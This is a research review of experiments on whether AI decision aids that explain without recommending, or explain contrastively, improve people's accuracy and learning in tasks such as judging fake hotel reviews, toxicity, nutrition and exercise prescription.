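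Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that, after training, people can do well with an aid that leaves them more of the decision. However, participants may simply have inferred the answer from the colours. In the paper's example review, seven words are red and three are green, so a count gives "deceptive", as the classifier predicted. Adding the predicted label to such a screen would change little. People who had taken the same tutorial but had no aid scored about ten points lower, so much of the benefit depended on seeing the colours. Looking at reviews where the colour count and the predicted label disagree could show how people used the colours.

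The third experiment compared highlights from the support vector machine with highlights from BERT, a neural language model that was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). People did better with the support vector machine's highlights, with or without a tutorial. A more accurate model gives better recommendations, but when an aid hides the recommendation, users benefit only if the explanation improves too.

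### A classifier worse than its users

The classifier in the hotel experiments was far better than the participants, which favours showing its answer. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested the opposite case. Their participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted how many of 54 other people had called each one toxic, choosing from four options that ranged from a small minority to a large majority. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model had misjudged, because they reasoned that an explanation is worth having only if it lets people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. The model was right on only 37.5% of the comments participants read.

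The explanation was red highlighting on the text that the model treated as toxic. Each group had 80 people.

| | Correct | Agreed with the model | Rated too mild | Rated too harsh | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

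None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Hiding the model's prediction should help most when the prediction is usually wrong, yet people who saw only the highlights did no better than people who saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction did stop people from moving towards it, since they agreed with the model about as often as people who had no aid.

The highlights did change which mistakes people made. People who saw them rated significantly more comments too mildly and significantly fewer too harshly. The model left a comment unmarked when it predicted low toxicity, and Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the marked text and overlooked the rest. If so, the aid reduced engagement with part of the material, even though it recommended nothing. People with highlights alone spent no more time on each comment than people without any aid.

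Carton and colleagues suggest that the lack of benefit may also arise because the hard part of this task is predicting how other people will react to a phrase, rather than finding the phrase. They also deliberately used an unusual sample of comments, so the experiment doesn't show how highlights would work with a typical stream. On the full set of comments, most of which were harmless, their classifier was right 86% of the time.

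### Written explanations from language models

At the time of these experiments, explaining a text classifier usually meant highlighting words. A language model can now write out what a word suggests and why, which removes one of the main obstacles Lai and Tan's participants faced.

The closest test of such explanations without a label comes from content moderation. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 people judged 30 posts, some with a short text explaining what prejudice the post implied or why it was harmless. On subtly toxic posts, explanations written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 points over no explanation, and those written by the language model GPT-3.5 raised it by 2.4. Median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Naming only the group that a post targeted added about four seconds but did not improve accuracy.

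The experts' explanations produced a larger gain partly because they were always right, while GPT-3.5's were right for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. When GPT-3.5 explained one of these posts as harmless, 39.8% of people judged it correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Zhang and colleagues could score each explanation as right or wrong because its wording implied a verdict. For example, "uses profanity without prejudice or hate" isn't a label, but it leaves the moderator little to work out. Written explanations can therefore help where highlights did not, partly because they are closer to recommendations, but this also brings back the risk that people will follow a wrong one.

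In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) gave language models the words that best predicted deception and asked what patterns explained them. The models proposed, for example, that "Chicago" reflects a habit of repeating prominent place and brand names, while "location" and "street" reflect the concrete geography of a real visit. Adding these patterns to the prompt raised the accuracy of all four models tested, though only to between 60% and 70%. Newer models may do better. Qu and colleagues also report that the patterns improved people's understanding of the cues. Participants in the 2020 study had asked for this information. In its preliminary interviews, all 12 participants who went through examples were confused about why the words suggested that a review was genuine or fake.

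In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a highlighted review alongside a language model's written account of why it was fake or genuine. Participants preferred the written account on all six measures, including ease of understanding and trust. But the written account stated the verdict, and the experiment measured participants' ratings, not whether they judged reviews correctly. The model had also classified every review in the study correctly, so nobody saw a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The tutorial that 90% of people found useful is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

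None of these studies measured how accurately people judged hotel reviews when given a written explanation of each review without the verdict. The later work makes it plausible that an explanation-only aid could now improve accuracy more than Lai and Tan's highlights did, but it doesn't show that such an aid would help as much as showing people the predicted label.

Fake reviews have also changed, because language models can now write them. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that people could tell real product reviews from ones written by language models only 50.8% of the time, and that language models did no better. The highlights in the hotel experiments came from a classifier that had found real differences between reviews people made up and reviews of actual stays. When a model can't find such differences, its label and explanation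 don't help readers much.

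## Nutrition choices: learning from an explanation alone

The highlights in the hotel experiments marked important words without saying what they meant, and Lai and Tan did not test whether people learned from them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used a more informative explanation, a single fact in plain words, and then tested people without it. In three nutrition experiments, people learned the fact when they saw it by itself before answering. When a recommendation came with it, they learned no more than they did without the fact.

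### Eight concepts, three questions each

Each question showed pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The format came from an online Nutrition Knowledge Test that Burgermaster, Gajos and colleagues had used with unpaid volunteers in *The Role of Explanations in Casual Observational Learning about Nutrition*. Each question tested one piece of knowledge, or concept, such as that avocados are high in fat or that soy beans are richer in protein than most beans.

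Participants worked on eight concepts, two for each nutrient, and met each concept in three different questions:

1. The pre-test question measured what they already knew. Afterwards they learned only whether they were right.
2. The intervention question came with one of the kinds of help under comparison.
3. The post-test question came without help and measured what they had learned.

The 24 questions came in random order, with the concepts mixed. Each concept's three questions were also randomly assigned, one each, to the pre-test, the intervention and the post-test, so a difference in difficulty could not favour one stage.

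Each experiment compared one AI design with the same two non-AI baselines. In the minimal feedback baseline, people answered the intervention question by themselves and then learned only whether they were right. In the explanation feedback baseline, they also saw the relevant fact after answering. The earlier work had found that people learned no more from minimal feedback than from no feedback, but significantly more when the fact was added. The two baselines therefore show roughly how much people learn from almost no teaching and from a method that works. Every participant went through all three conditions, with different concepts in each.

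The AI was a simulation called the Meal Assistant. The instructions described it as an experimental system that was usually but not always right, although it was in fact always right. Participants who had its help on a question weren't told whether their answer was correct, because people making real decisions often don't find out.

### Normalised change

Someone who starts at 90% correct can gain only ten points, while someone who starts at 50% can gain fifty. To put people on one scale, Gajos and Mamykina used normalised change, which divides a gain by the largest gain possible and a loss by the largest loss possible. If *a* is the share of pre-test questions a person got right and *b* the share of later questions, the normalised change *c* is:

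- (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *b* is greater than *a*
- (*b* − *a*) / *a* if *b* is less than *a*
- 0 if the two are equal

A person who improves from 50% to 75% correct gets a score of (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, because they made half of the possible improvement. A person who falls from 75% to 50% gets −0.25 / 0.75, or about −0.33. Gajos and Mamykina call the change from the pre-test to the intervention "immediate benefit" and the change from the pre-test to the post-test "learning".

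The measure, normalised change, comes from physics teaching. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) explain in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* that an older version, normalised gain, divided losses as well as gains by the room for improvement. A student who started near a perfect score and then slipped could get a very large negative result. Normalised change always stays between −1 and +1, but it still depends on where people start, which makes the nutrition scores hard to interpret on their own.

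Eight concepts spread over three conditions leave an average of fewer than three per condition. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of getting any question right, learns nothing, and has three concepts in a condition. Their average normalised change would be about +0.12 rather than zero, because when people start above 50%, their gains are divided by a smaller number than their losses. If they followed a perfect aid every time, they would average about 0.66 rather than 1, because about a third of such people would get every pre-test question right and score zero for having no room to improve.

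The true starting level may have been different, but the example suggests that a score of 0.15 can mean no learning and that 0.42 is a larger benefit than it appears. Comparisons within an experiment are still fair because the same people provided the scores for all three conditions.

### What people learned from each design

In the first experiment, the Meal Assistant recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact before people answered. In the second, which used the usual form of cognitive forcing, people gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and the fact, and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the fact and had to work out the answer. This design came from Dey and colleagues' finding that people learned more about a building when their tablet showed no turn arrows.

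| Average normalised change | Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | Own answer first, then both (268 people) | Explanation only (221 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefit: AI design | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.422 |
| Immediate benefit: minimal feedback | 0.167 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Immediate benefit: explanation feedback | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.144 |
| Learning: AI design | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.342 |
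| Learning: minimal feedback | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Learning: explanation feedback | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |

All three designs helped people answer the current question significantly better than either baseline did. Only the explanation-only design led to significantly more learning than minimal feedback.

In the first experiment, people learned significantly more when they saw the fact as feedback (0.325) than when they saw the same fact beside a recommendation (0.206), which shows that the fact itself was not the problem. Learning from the fact beside a recommendation was not significantly different from learning with minimal feedback.

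Gajos and Mamykina expected the second design to work because earlier research had found that answering first reduced over-reliance. People used the advice, and their final answers were significantly better than their first ones, but they learned no more than with minimal feedback.

In the third experiment, people did not learn significantly more or less from the explanation alone than from explanation feedback. This is a good result for the explanation-only aid, because only explanation feedback also told people whether they were right. The aid's advantage over minimal feedback had an effect size of *r* = 0.23, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.1) and a medium one (0.3).

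Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new participants, and every significant difference recurred with a similar effect size. Their paper reports 300 participants for this replication in the introduction but 270 in the results. The participant table gives a total of 270, but its counts by source and by gender each add up to 300. The discrepancy is too small to undermine the conclusion.

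The two groups of participants also differed. In the original experiment, 185 of the 221 were paid Mechanical Turk workers. In the replication, all were unpaid volunteers from LabintheWild, a website where people take tests to see how they compare with others. Both groups produced the same result, so the original finding is unlikely to have been due to chance or to have depended on one kind of participant.

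### Did people think harder?

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learned from the explanation alone because they had to engage with it. Someone who sees only a fact about avocados has to connect it to the two meals, whereas someone who sees a recommended meal can just choose it.

They draw on ICAP, a framework from the learning sciences named after the four kinds of behaviour it ranks: passive, active, constructive and interactive. For example, listening to a lecture is passive, and working something out from it is constructive. ICAP predicts that people engage more and learn more at each step from passive to interactive.

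There is a lot of evidence that constructive work helps people learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves produced moderate gains. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises further research in which people learned more by working out an answer than by receiving it, and students learned less if they clicked through a tutor's hints to reach the solution. People can also learn from failed attempts if they then see the right answer.

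Trattner also distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying a correct verdict from tasks that require them to check the evidence. People can copy a verdict on the nutrition question only when they see the recommendation, because the fact alone doesn't include one.

However, people can still learn when they see the answer. Trattner notes that novices learn well from worked examples, which show both the solution and the steps, especially if they explain the steps to themselves. A recommendation with its explanation is similar to a worked example. The people in the first experiment may not have learned from it because they had no reason to study it. Giving them some other reason to study it might have worked as well as hiding the answer.

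The experiments can't confirm that engagement caused the learning, because Gajos and Mamykina inferred engagement from the learning itself. They did not measure engagement directly because the existing questionnaires were better suited to classrooms and long courses than to questions that take a few seconds.

The results could also have a simpler cause. People may have skipped the explanation when a recommendation was on the screen but read it when it was the only help available, and reading it once may have been enough to remember it. The layout could have contributed, since green arrows pointed to the fact in the explanation-only design and to the recommended meal in the other two. Gajos and Mamykina think that the arrows had very little effect, because people also learned from explanation feedback that had no such emphasis. But people who have just found out that they were wrong have another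 reason to read the explanation, so this comparison does not rule out an effect of the arrows.

Knowing which account is right would help designers. If people only need to read the fact to learn from it, a designer could keep the recommendation and make the fact harder to miss. If they need to reason from the fact, the designer has to hide the recommendation at least until they have done so.

Neither account easily explains the second experiment. People committed to an answer and then saw the fact, just as they did with explanation feedback, yet they learned far less (0.121 against 0.354). Gajos and Mamykina offer three possible reasons. People may have paid less attention to information from an AI than to information from human experts. They may have treated the fact as optional reading because it was not presented as a verdict on their answer. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommended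 meal without combining the fact with what they knew. Showing only the fact after the first answer would test the third reason, since people would have no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Gajos and Mamykina measured it with four questionnaire items because they worried that a design that makes people think would mainly help those who already like thinking. They combined data from the original explanation-only experiment and its replication, then split people at a score of 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave a low group of 229 and a high group of 207. The total of 436 is smaller than the two samples combined, perhaps because some people skipped the questionnaire.

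With the explanation alone, the high group learned significantly more than the low group (0.388 against 0.255). The groups did not differ significantly under either baseline. This is the best support in the experiments for the engagement account, because the trait made a clear difference only when people had to use the explanation to find the answer. The support is still fairly weak, because the evidence for that difference is only moderate (*p* = 0.02), and finding a significant gap in one condition but not in the other two does not show that the gaps differ.

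The low group probably learned something too. It scored 0.255, well above the 0.138 that the whole original sample scored with minimal feedback. The finding therefore raises a concern about fairness more than it suggests that the design fails for people who dislike effort.

Gajos and Mamykina did not give the questionnaire in the first experiment, so it is unclear whether people who enjoy thinking would also have learned from a fact that came with a recommendation. If so, hiding the recommendation would help them less than the comparison of 0.388 and 0.255 suggests.

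### Comparing three separate samples

The immediate benefit was 0.422 with the explanation alone and 0.341 with the recommendation and explanation. Withholding the recommendation may not have caused the difference, because the two figures come from separate experiments and Gajos and Mamykina did not randomly assign people between them. Paid workers made up 14% of the first sample, 31% of the second and 84% of the third. People in the third experiment were also older on average than those in the first, 38 against 33.

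Because every experiment included minimal feedback, a rough correction is to subtract the minimal-feedback score from the AI design's score. This leaves an immediate benefit of 0.28 for answering first, 0.26 for the explanation alone and 0.17 for the recommendation and explanation. The explanation-only design no longer comes first, which shows how easily the order can change, but these differences still aren't randomised comparisons, so they don't show that answering first is best.

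The same subtraction for learning gives 0.02, −0.04 and 0.20. The 0.20, for the explanation-only design, exceeds the other two values by much more than the baselines changed between experiments. The replication's unpaid volunteers, who came from the same website as most of the people in the first experiment, learned from the explanation alone, so a difference between paid workers and volunteers is unlikely to explain the gap in learning.

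The evidence that hiding the recommendation improved learning is fairly good, though indirect, but the evidence that it improved decisions is poor. Researchers could easily test both effects directly by having each participant use all three AI designs on different concepts, just as each participant here used the two baselines and one AI design.

### An aid that was never wrong

The model in the nutrition experiments was always right, so people could not over-rely on it. The experiments therefore can't show whether an explanation-only aid would help people catch a model's mistakes, and Gajos and Mamykina leave this question to future work.

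An aid like the Meal Assistant could fail by giving a false fact, such as that cucumbers are a significant source of protein, or a true fact that points to the wrong meal. For example, one meal might contain a few slices of avocado and the other a large amount of cheese. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is true, but someone who relied on it to find the meal with more fat would pick the one with less. The experiments avoided this problem because each question depended on a single concept.

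A person who knows about cheese might catch the second mistake, and having to connect the fact to the meals might make this more likely. But they might equally accept the mistake, because the fact is true and the screen doesn't show the conclusion they should doubt. Finding out which is more common would require an experiment with wrong or misleading facts.

Errors could also do more lasting damage if the design teaches well, because people who learn a correct fact better when they have to use it may learn a false one better too. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study of architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. An explanation-only aid therefore needs accurate explanations for later decisions as well as the current one.

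Gajos and Mamykina see the assistant's perfect accuracy as a strength of the first two experiments, since people failed to learn from recommendations and explanations even under ideal conditions. But those conditions may not have been ideal for learning. Trattner's theory predicts that people check an assistant's verdicts less when they believe it is reliable, and therefore learn less from a perfect assistant than from one they know makes mistakes. So far Trattner has tested this prediction only in simulations based on the theory's assumptions, not with people.

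The objection has limited force here because the instructions warned people that the Meal Assistant was sometimes wrong, and they received no feedback that would have shown them it was always right. They still did not learn from its explanations when a recommendation came with them. However, noticing an error might have made them read more carefully than the warning did.

### A fact that nearly gives the answer

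If users must decide which of two meals has more fat, and the only help is a statement that avocados are a significant source of fat, they can easily infer the suggested answer by checking which meal contains avocado. In Silver's terms, this is quasi-suggestive guidance. It is therefore unsurprising that hiding the recommendation reduced correct decisions little or not at all, whereas Lai and Tan's participants were more than ten percentage points less accurate when they saw highlights without the predicted label.

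Gajos and Mamykina attribute part of that difference to the type of explanation. Their explanations were contrastive, giving only the information needed to choose one option over the other. The alternative is obvious when there are two meals, but an aid for choosing among ten possible treatments would have to predict which ones the doctor was considering before it could explain the relevant difference, and they regard this as an unsolved problem. In the house-price experiment in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), the explanation-only group instead saw numerical weights of evidence for a hidden choice among three price levels.

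Unlike many AI explanations, the facts also applied beyond the decision they explained. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" explains one answer but applies to every meal with avocado in it, and it is exactly the knowledge the post-test required. A set of feature weights for one loan application, or a highlighted region on one X-ray, is much less informative about the next case. The learning result therefore applies most directly to aids that can state a general rule. Language models can do this much more easily than the highlighting tools of 2019, though the rule a model gives may not be the one that determined its answer.

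People also had to remember the facts only briefly. The median participant finished the study in six minutes. With 24 questions in random order, the post-test question on a concept came on average about six questions after the intervention, which at that pace is a minute and a half or less. The experiments show that people learned the facts and could apply them to new meals shortly afterwards, but not that they still knew them a week later, a limitation Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge.

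The participants also had no particular expertise in nutrition, and nothing important depended on their answers. A doctor might study an explanation carefully even with a recommendation beside it, so hiding the recommendation might have less effect. A doctor might also already know every fact the aid offered and learn little from it.

The learning may not have been entirely "incidental", because participants knew they were taking a nutrition test and would see their score, so some may have been trying to learn. This doubt is less serious, since how people processed the fact probably mattered more than whether they intended to remember it. Trattner cites classic memory experiments in which people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many whether or not they knew they were supposed to learn them.

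### Later evidence

No one appears to have independently replicated the nutrition experiments as of late 2026. The closest later test, in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), used exercise prescriptions and an aid that was wrong on 4 of 15 questions. Hiding the recommendation improved learning only for people low in need for cognition, and they also over-relied more. In the nutrition experiments, by contrast, people high in the trait learned more from the explanation alone. Both results could be true if people who enjoy thinking study an explanation whether or not they can see the recommendation, since they would then learn more overall but gain less from having it hidden.

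Other studies support the first nutrition experiment more than the third. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations considerably improved people's performance at classifying images while they worked with an AI, but did not notably improve their long-term knowledge. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people could learn even with the recommendation in view if the explanation contrasted it with the choice they were likely to make.

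Unlike the nutrition experiments, an experiment with logic puzzles measured effort separately from learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 people to put six objects in the right order using five clues. People first worked alone, then worked for 20 minutes while two of the three groups could request help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, with a larger deduction for one of the two groups. The help gave part of the answer without an explanation, so it was a partial recommendation.

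By the end, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with the cheaper help was slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those with the more expensive help. Wu and colleagues also found more improvement among people who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working before they first asked for help. Once the analysis took this share and initial ability into account, the number of requests made no clear difference to improvement.

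This fits the idea that people learn from their own work on a problem, and that help harms learning when it replaces that work. But people chose how long to work before asking, and those who persisted may already have been more motivated. The experiment also had no explanation-only group, so it provides evidence about the proposed mechanism but not about aids that explain without recommending.

The longest test of a similar idea is a 12-week field experiment with more than 200 students from chess clubs, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. All the students trained on the same app and received automatic tips that alerted them to something in the position. Some could also ask the AI to reveal a solution whenever they liked. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, students who could ask for help improved by 30%, while those who received only the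 automatic tips improved by 64%.

Both groups of chess students kept the tips but differed in their access to the solution, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the harm done by an available answer than comparing two entirely different aids would. The result also covers three months of practice, whereas the nutrition post-test followed within minutes. But the tips were alerts during play, not explanations of a hidden recommendation. The students had also joined chess clubs and presumably wanted to improve. People who use a decision aid at work may care only about finishing the task and may put less effort into working out what a tip means.

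## Exercise prescription and school mathematics: later tests of learning

The nutrition experiments suggest that people learn from an explanation when they have to find the answer themselves. They don't show that hiding the answer is necessary, since a better explanation, or a stronger reason to read it, might work as well. In three later projects relevant to this question, people practised with help and then took a test without it.

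### Choosing the type of help for each question

A designer can hide the recommendation from only some people, or on only some questions. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and three colleagues, describes an aid that selects the type of help for each person and each question.

Participants saw two sets of exercises and picked the one that better suited a fictional person, such as Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who did little exercise and wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, decided the right answers. Each answer depended on one of four concepts: the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, their medical condition, or safety.

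The aid could offer four types of help:

- nothing
- an explanation only, such as the fact that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommended set of exercises together with the explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and the explanation

The simulated aid was wrong on roughly a quarter of the questions. On those questions, it gave a true fact that favoured the worse set. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, it might state that running makes full use of the intensity the person can manage. The nutrition experiments had excluded such true but misleading facts.

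To select the help, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. They did this offline, meaning that the program learned from records of earlier participants and didn't experiment on new ones. For each question, the program used five pieces of information, which together make up the "state":

1. whether the person was high or low in need for cognition
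2. which of the four concepts the question depended on
3. whether the aid was right on this question
4. how well the person had done so far on that concept (high or low)
5. how well they had done on three opening questions without help (high or low)

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The reward for giving a certain type of help in a certain state was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

where *p* is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is 1 if they later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight *λ* determines how much learning counts compared with immediate accuracy.

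The program kept a running estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the value of each type of help *a* in each state *s*. After each recorded decision, it adjusted the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* sets the size of the adjustment, *s*′ is the person's state at the next question, and *γ* determines how much future rewards count. The maximum is over the types of help available at that next question. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set both *λ* and *γ* to 0, so *Q* estimates how often people in that state answer correctly with that help. If the estimate is 0.60 and *α* is 0.1, a correct answer raises it to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. To optimise learning, they set *λ* to 1 and *γ* to 0.99, so that only later test results counted.

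The result was two rules for choosing help, an accuracy policy and a learning policy. Each gave whichever help had the highest estimate in the person's current state.

The records came from 142 people, who each answered 24 practice questions with varying types of help. This gave about 3,400 decisions across 256 combinations of state and help, or roughly 13 per combination. The learning policy was based on especially limited evidence, because each test had only one question per concept.

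The accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation and explanation when the aid was right, and mostly gave no help when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button instead. This made little difference because they had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait.

The learning policy favoured showing the explanation alone to people low in need for cognition, and more often added the recommendation for people high in the trait. This would fit if people high in the trait study explanations whether or not they also see a recommendation.

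### Results by need for cognition

The researchers then tested the policies on new participants. In the first experiment, 316 people answered six questions without help, 21 with help, and another six without. One group always saw the recommendation and explanation, and the other two got either the accuracy policy or the learning policy for their level of need for cognition. The second experiment had 964 people, longer tests, 15 practice questions and more groups, including one that always saw only the explanation.

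| Scores on the later test without help | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: learning policy compared with accuracy policy | Learning policy better | No significant difference |
| First experiment: learning policy compared with always showing the recommendation and explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Second experiment: learning policy compared with accuracy policy | No significant difference | No significant difference |
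| Second experiment: always showing only the explanation compared with always showing both | Explanation only better | No significant difference |

The last row reports the only direct test of hiding the answer, and it supports hiding it only for people low in need for cognition. Even for them, the evidence is weak. The comparison was between 76 people who saw only the explanation and 65 who saw the explanation and the answer, and the difference was just significant (*p* = 0.04). An overall comparison of the six groups in the second experiment found no significant differences in learning at either level of need for cognition.

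In the first experiment, the learning policy often hid the recommendation from people low in need for cognition, yet they learned no more than people who always saw it. The researchers suspect that their explanations limited learning in both experiments. To choose well for Daniel, people sometimes had to weigh his goals against his preferences, but the explanations gave only facts about exercises and did not cover how to make such trade-offs.

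The accuracy policy worked better. In both experiments, people got more practice questions right with it than when they always saw the recommendation and explanation. In the second, it also beat always showing only the explanation. In the first, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with this policy, compared with 71% for the aid alone and 59% for people alone. But the policy relied on knowing when the aid was wrong, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A real aid would have to use its own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and would sometimes withhold good advice or give bad advice.

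More surprisingly, when the aid was wrong in the second experiment, people low in need for cognition were more likely to choose the wrong set if they saw only the explanation than if they also saw the recommendation. This result is also only just significant (*p* = 0.04), but people in the first experiment likewise over-relied on the aid more with the explanation alone than with the other types of help.

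One possible reason is that a recommendation gives people a conclusion they can doubt. Someone who sees "choose the set with running" may check it against Daniel's goals and reject it, while someone who sees only a true statement about running has no recommendation to reject and may take the statement as a hint. The researchers suggest that people sometimes think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. This would also explain why learning and over-reliance were almost uncorrelated in the first experiment (*r* = 0.008). If more thinking always protected people from the aid's mistakes, those who learned more should have over-relied less.

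### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

In their next experiment, Buçinca and colleagues still showed the recommendation but changed the explanation. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the recommended option, so someone who had another option in mind doesn't learn why the recommendation is better than their own choice. A contrastive explanation compares the recommendation with that choice.

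One fictional person was Natalie, a 62-year-old retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The aid recommended pilates, and the screen also showed that many people would choose resistance training for her. According to the explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. The ordinary explanation instead described how pilates suited her fitness level, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities.

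To write such an explanation before the person has answered, the aid has to predict what they are likely to choose. It did this in several steps:

1. The researchers asked 20 people to choose exercises for five fictional characters each, without help. There were seven exercises to choose from, so each choice showed that a person preferred one exercise to six others. The 100 choices gave 600 such comparisons.
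2. From these comparisons, a linear classifier learned how much weight people give to intensity, goals and preferences. It could then score any exercise for any character by adding up the weighted features.
3. For a new character, the aid took the exercise with the highest score, leaving out the one it was recommending. This was the predicted human answer.
4. The aid compared the two exercises using another set of weights, which came from the kinesiology expert's judgements. For each feature *k*, it calculated *w*ₖ*g*ₖ(recommended) − *w*ₖ*g*ₖ(predicted), where *g*ₖ measures how well an exercise fits the character on that feature and *w*ₖ is the expert's weight. A positive result counts in favour of the recommendation, and a negative one in favour of the predicted answer.
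5. GPT-4 turned the differences into a short text.

The classifier's predictions were only moderately good. Tested on people it had not learned from, it correctly predicted which of two exercises they preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also made the same prediction for everyone, although people's choices varied considerably, so many participants must have read an argument against an answer they weren't considering.

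The researchers recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. Each answered five questions without help, 14 with one of the designs below, and another five without help. The aid was right on ten of the 14 practice questions. The percentages are adjusted for scores on the first five questions.

| | Correct during practice | Followed the aid when it was wrong | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
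| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Recommendation and contrast with the predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Recommendation and contrast with a random answer | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and contrast with that answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer did significantly better on the later test than people who saw the ordinary explanation (*p* = 0.02), and no worse during practice. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. This result is the best evidence against the idea that people learn only if an aid hides its answer.

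However, it is less clear that predicting people's answers caused the gain. The contrast with the predicted answer did not produce significantly more learning than the contrast with a random one (*p* = 0.09). This comparison may have understated the value of a good prediction, because most of the seven exercises met some of a character's needs and random alternatives were therefore often fairly sensible.

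The results for people who answered first are harder to reconcile with the theory. They did not learn significantly more than people given the ordinary explanation, even though the aid could explain why their actual choice was worse. This may be partly because those who had already chosen the recommended exercise got an ordinary explanation, since there was no disagreement to explain. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast with a predicted answer from the start.

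The comparisons with the no-AI group are slightly less reliable than those between the AI groups. The researchers excluded people with under 20% accuracy from the AI groups, because they might have misunderstood the task, but not from the no-AI group. This could have made the AI groups look better than they were. It should matter much less for the comparison between ordinary and contrastive explanations, since the rule applied to both groups.

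Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the aid was wrong, people with any AI help chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, while people without AI got the same questions right 29% of the time. The researchers had made the aid's mistakes hard to catch. It recommended the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose anyway, and the alternative in the contrast was also wrong. Comparing a wrong recommendation with the right answer might have helped more, which Buçinca and colleagues leave as a question for future work.

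### Can a better explanation replace hiding the answer?

None of the five groups saw an explanation without a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations teach people more or less than hiding the recommendation would. Comparing the gains with those in the nutrition experiments would be misleading because the tasks, tests and measures of learning all differ.

The explanations in the nutrition experiments were also contrastive, but they did not help people learn when a recommendation was visible, so something else must have helped the exercise participants. Repetition may have helped, because they applied the same few principles to 14 characters, whereas nutrition participants saw each fact only once before the test. Another possible reason is that the exercise participants had seven options instead of two, so naming a tempting wrong answer gave them information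 they didn't have.

Repetition may also have helped people learn from ordinary explanations, so a failure to learn from one explanation beside a recommendation does not mean that people would learn nothing from dozens. The group that saw ordinary explanations scored 39% on the later test, compared with 32% for the group without AI. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the estimated effect (*d* = 0.30, 95% CI 0.03 to 0.57) is consistent with a real benefit.

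To compare the two approaches fairly, an experiment would have to show or hide the recommendation and, in each case, give either an ordinary or a contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanation used in this experiment named the recommended exercise, so hiding the recommendation would require rewriting the text. Buçinca and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a design that would solve this problem by showing only the consideration the person is probably overlooking, such as the fact that cardio exercise supports weight loss. The aid would give only an explanation, and would choose it by predicting the person's mistake.

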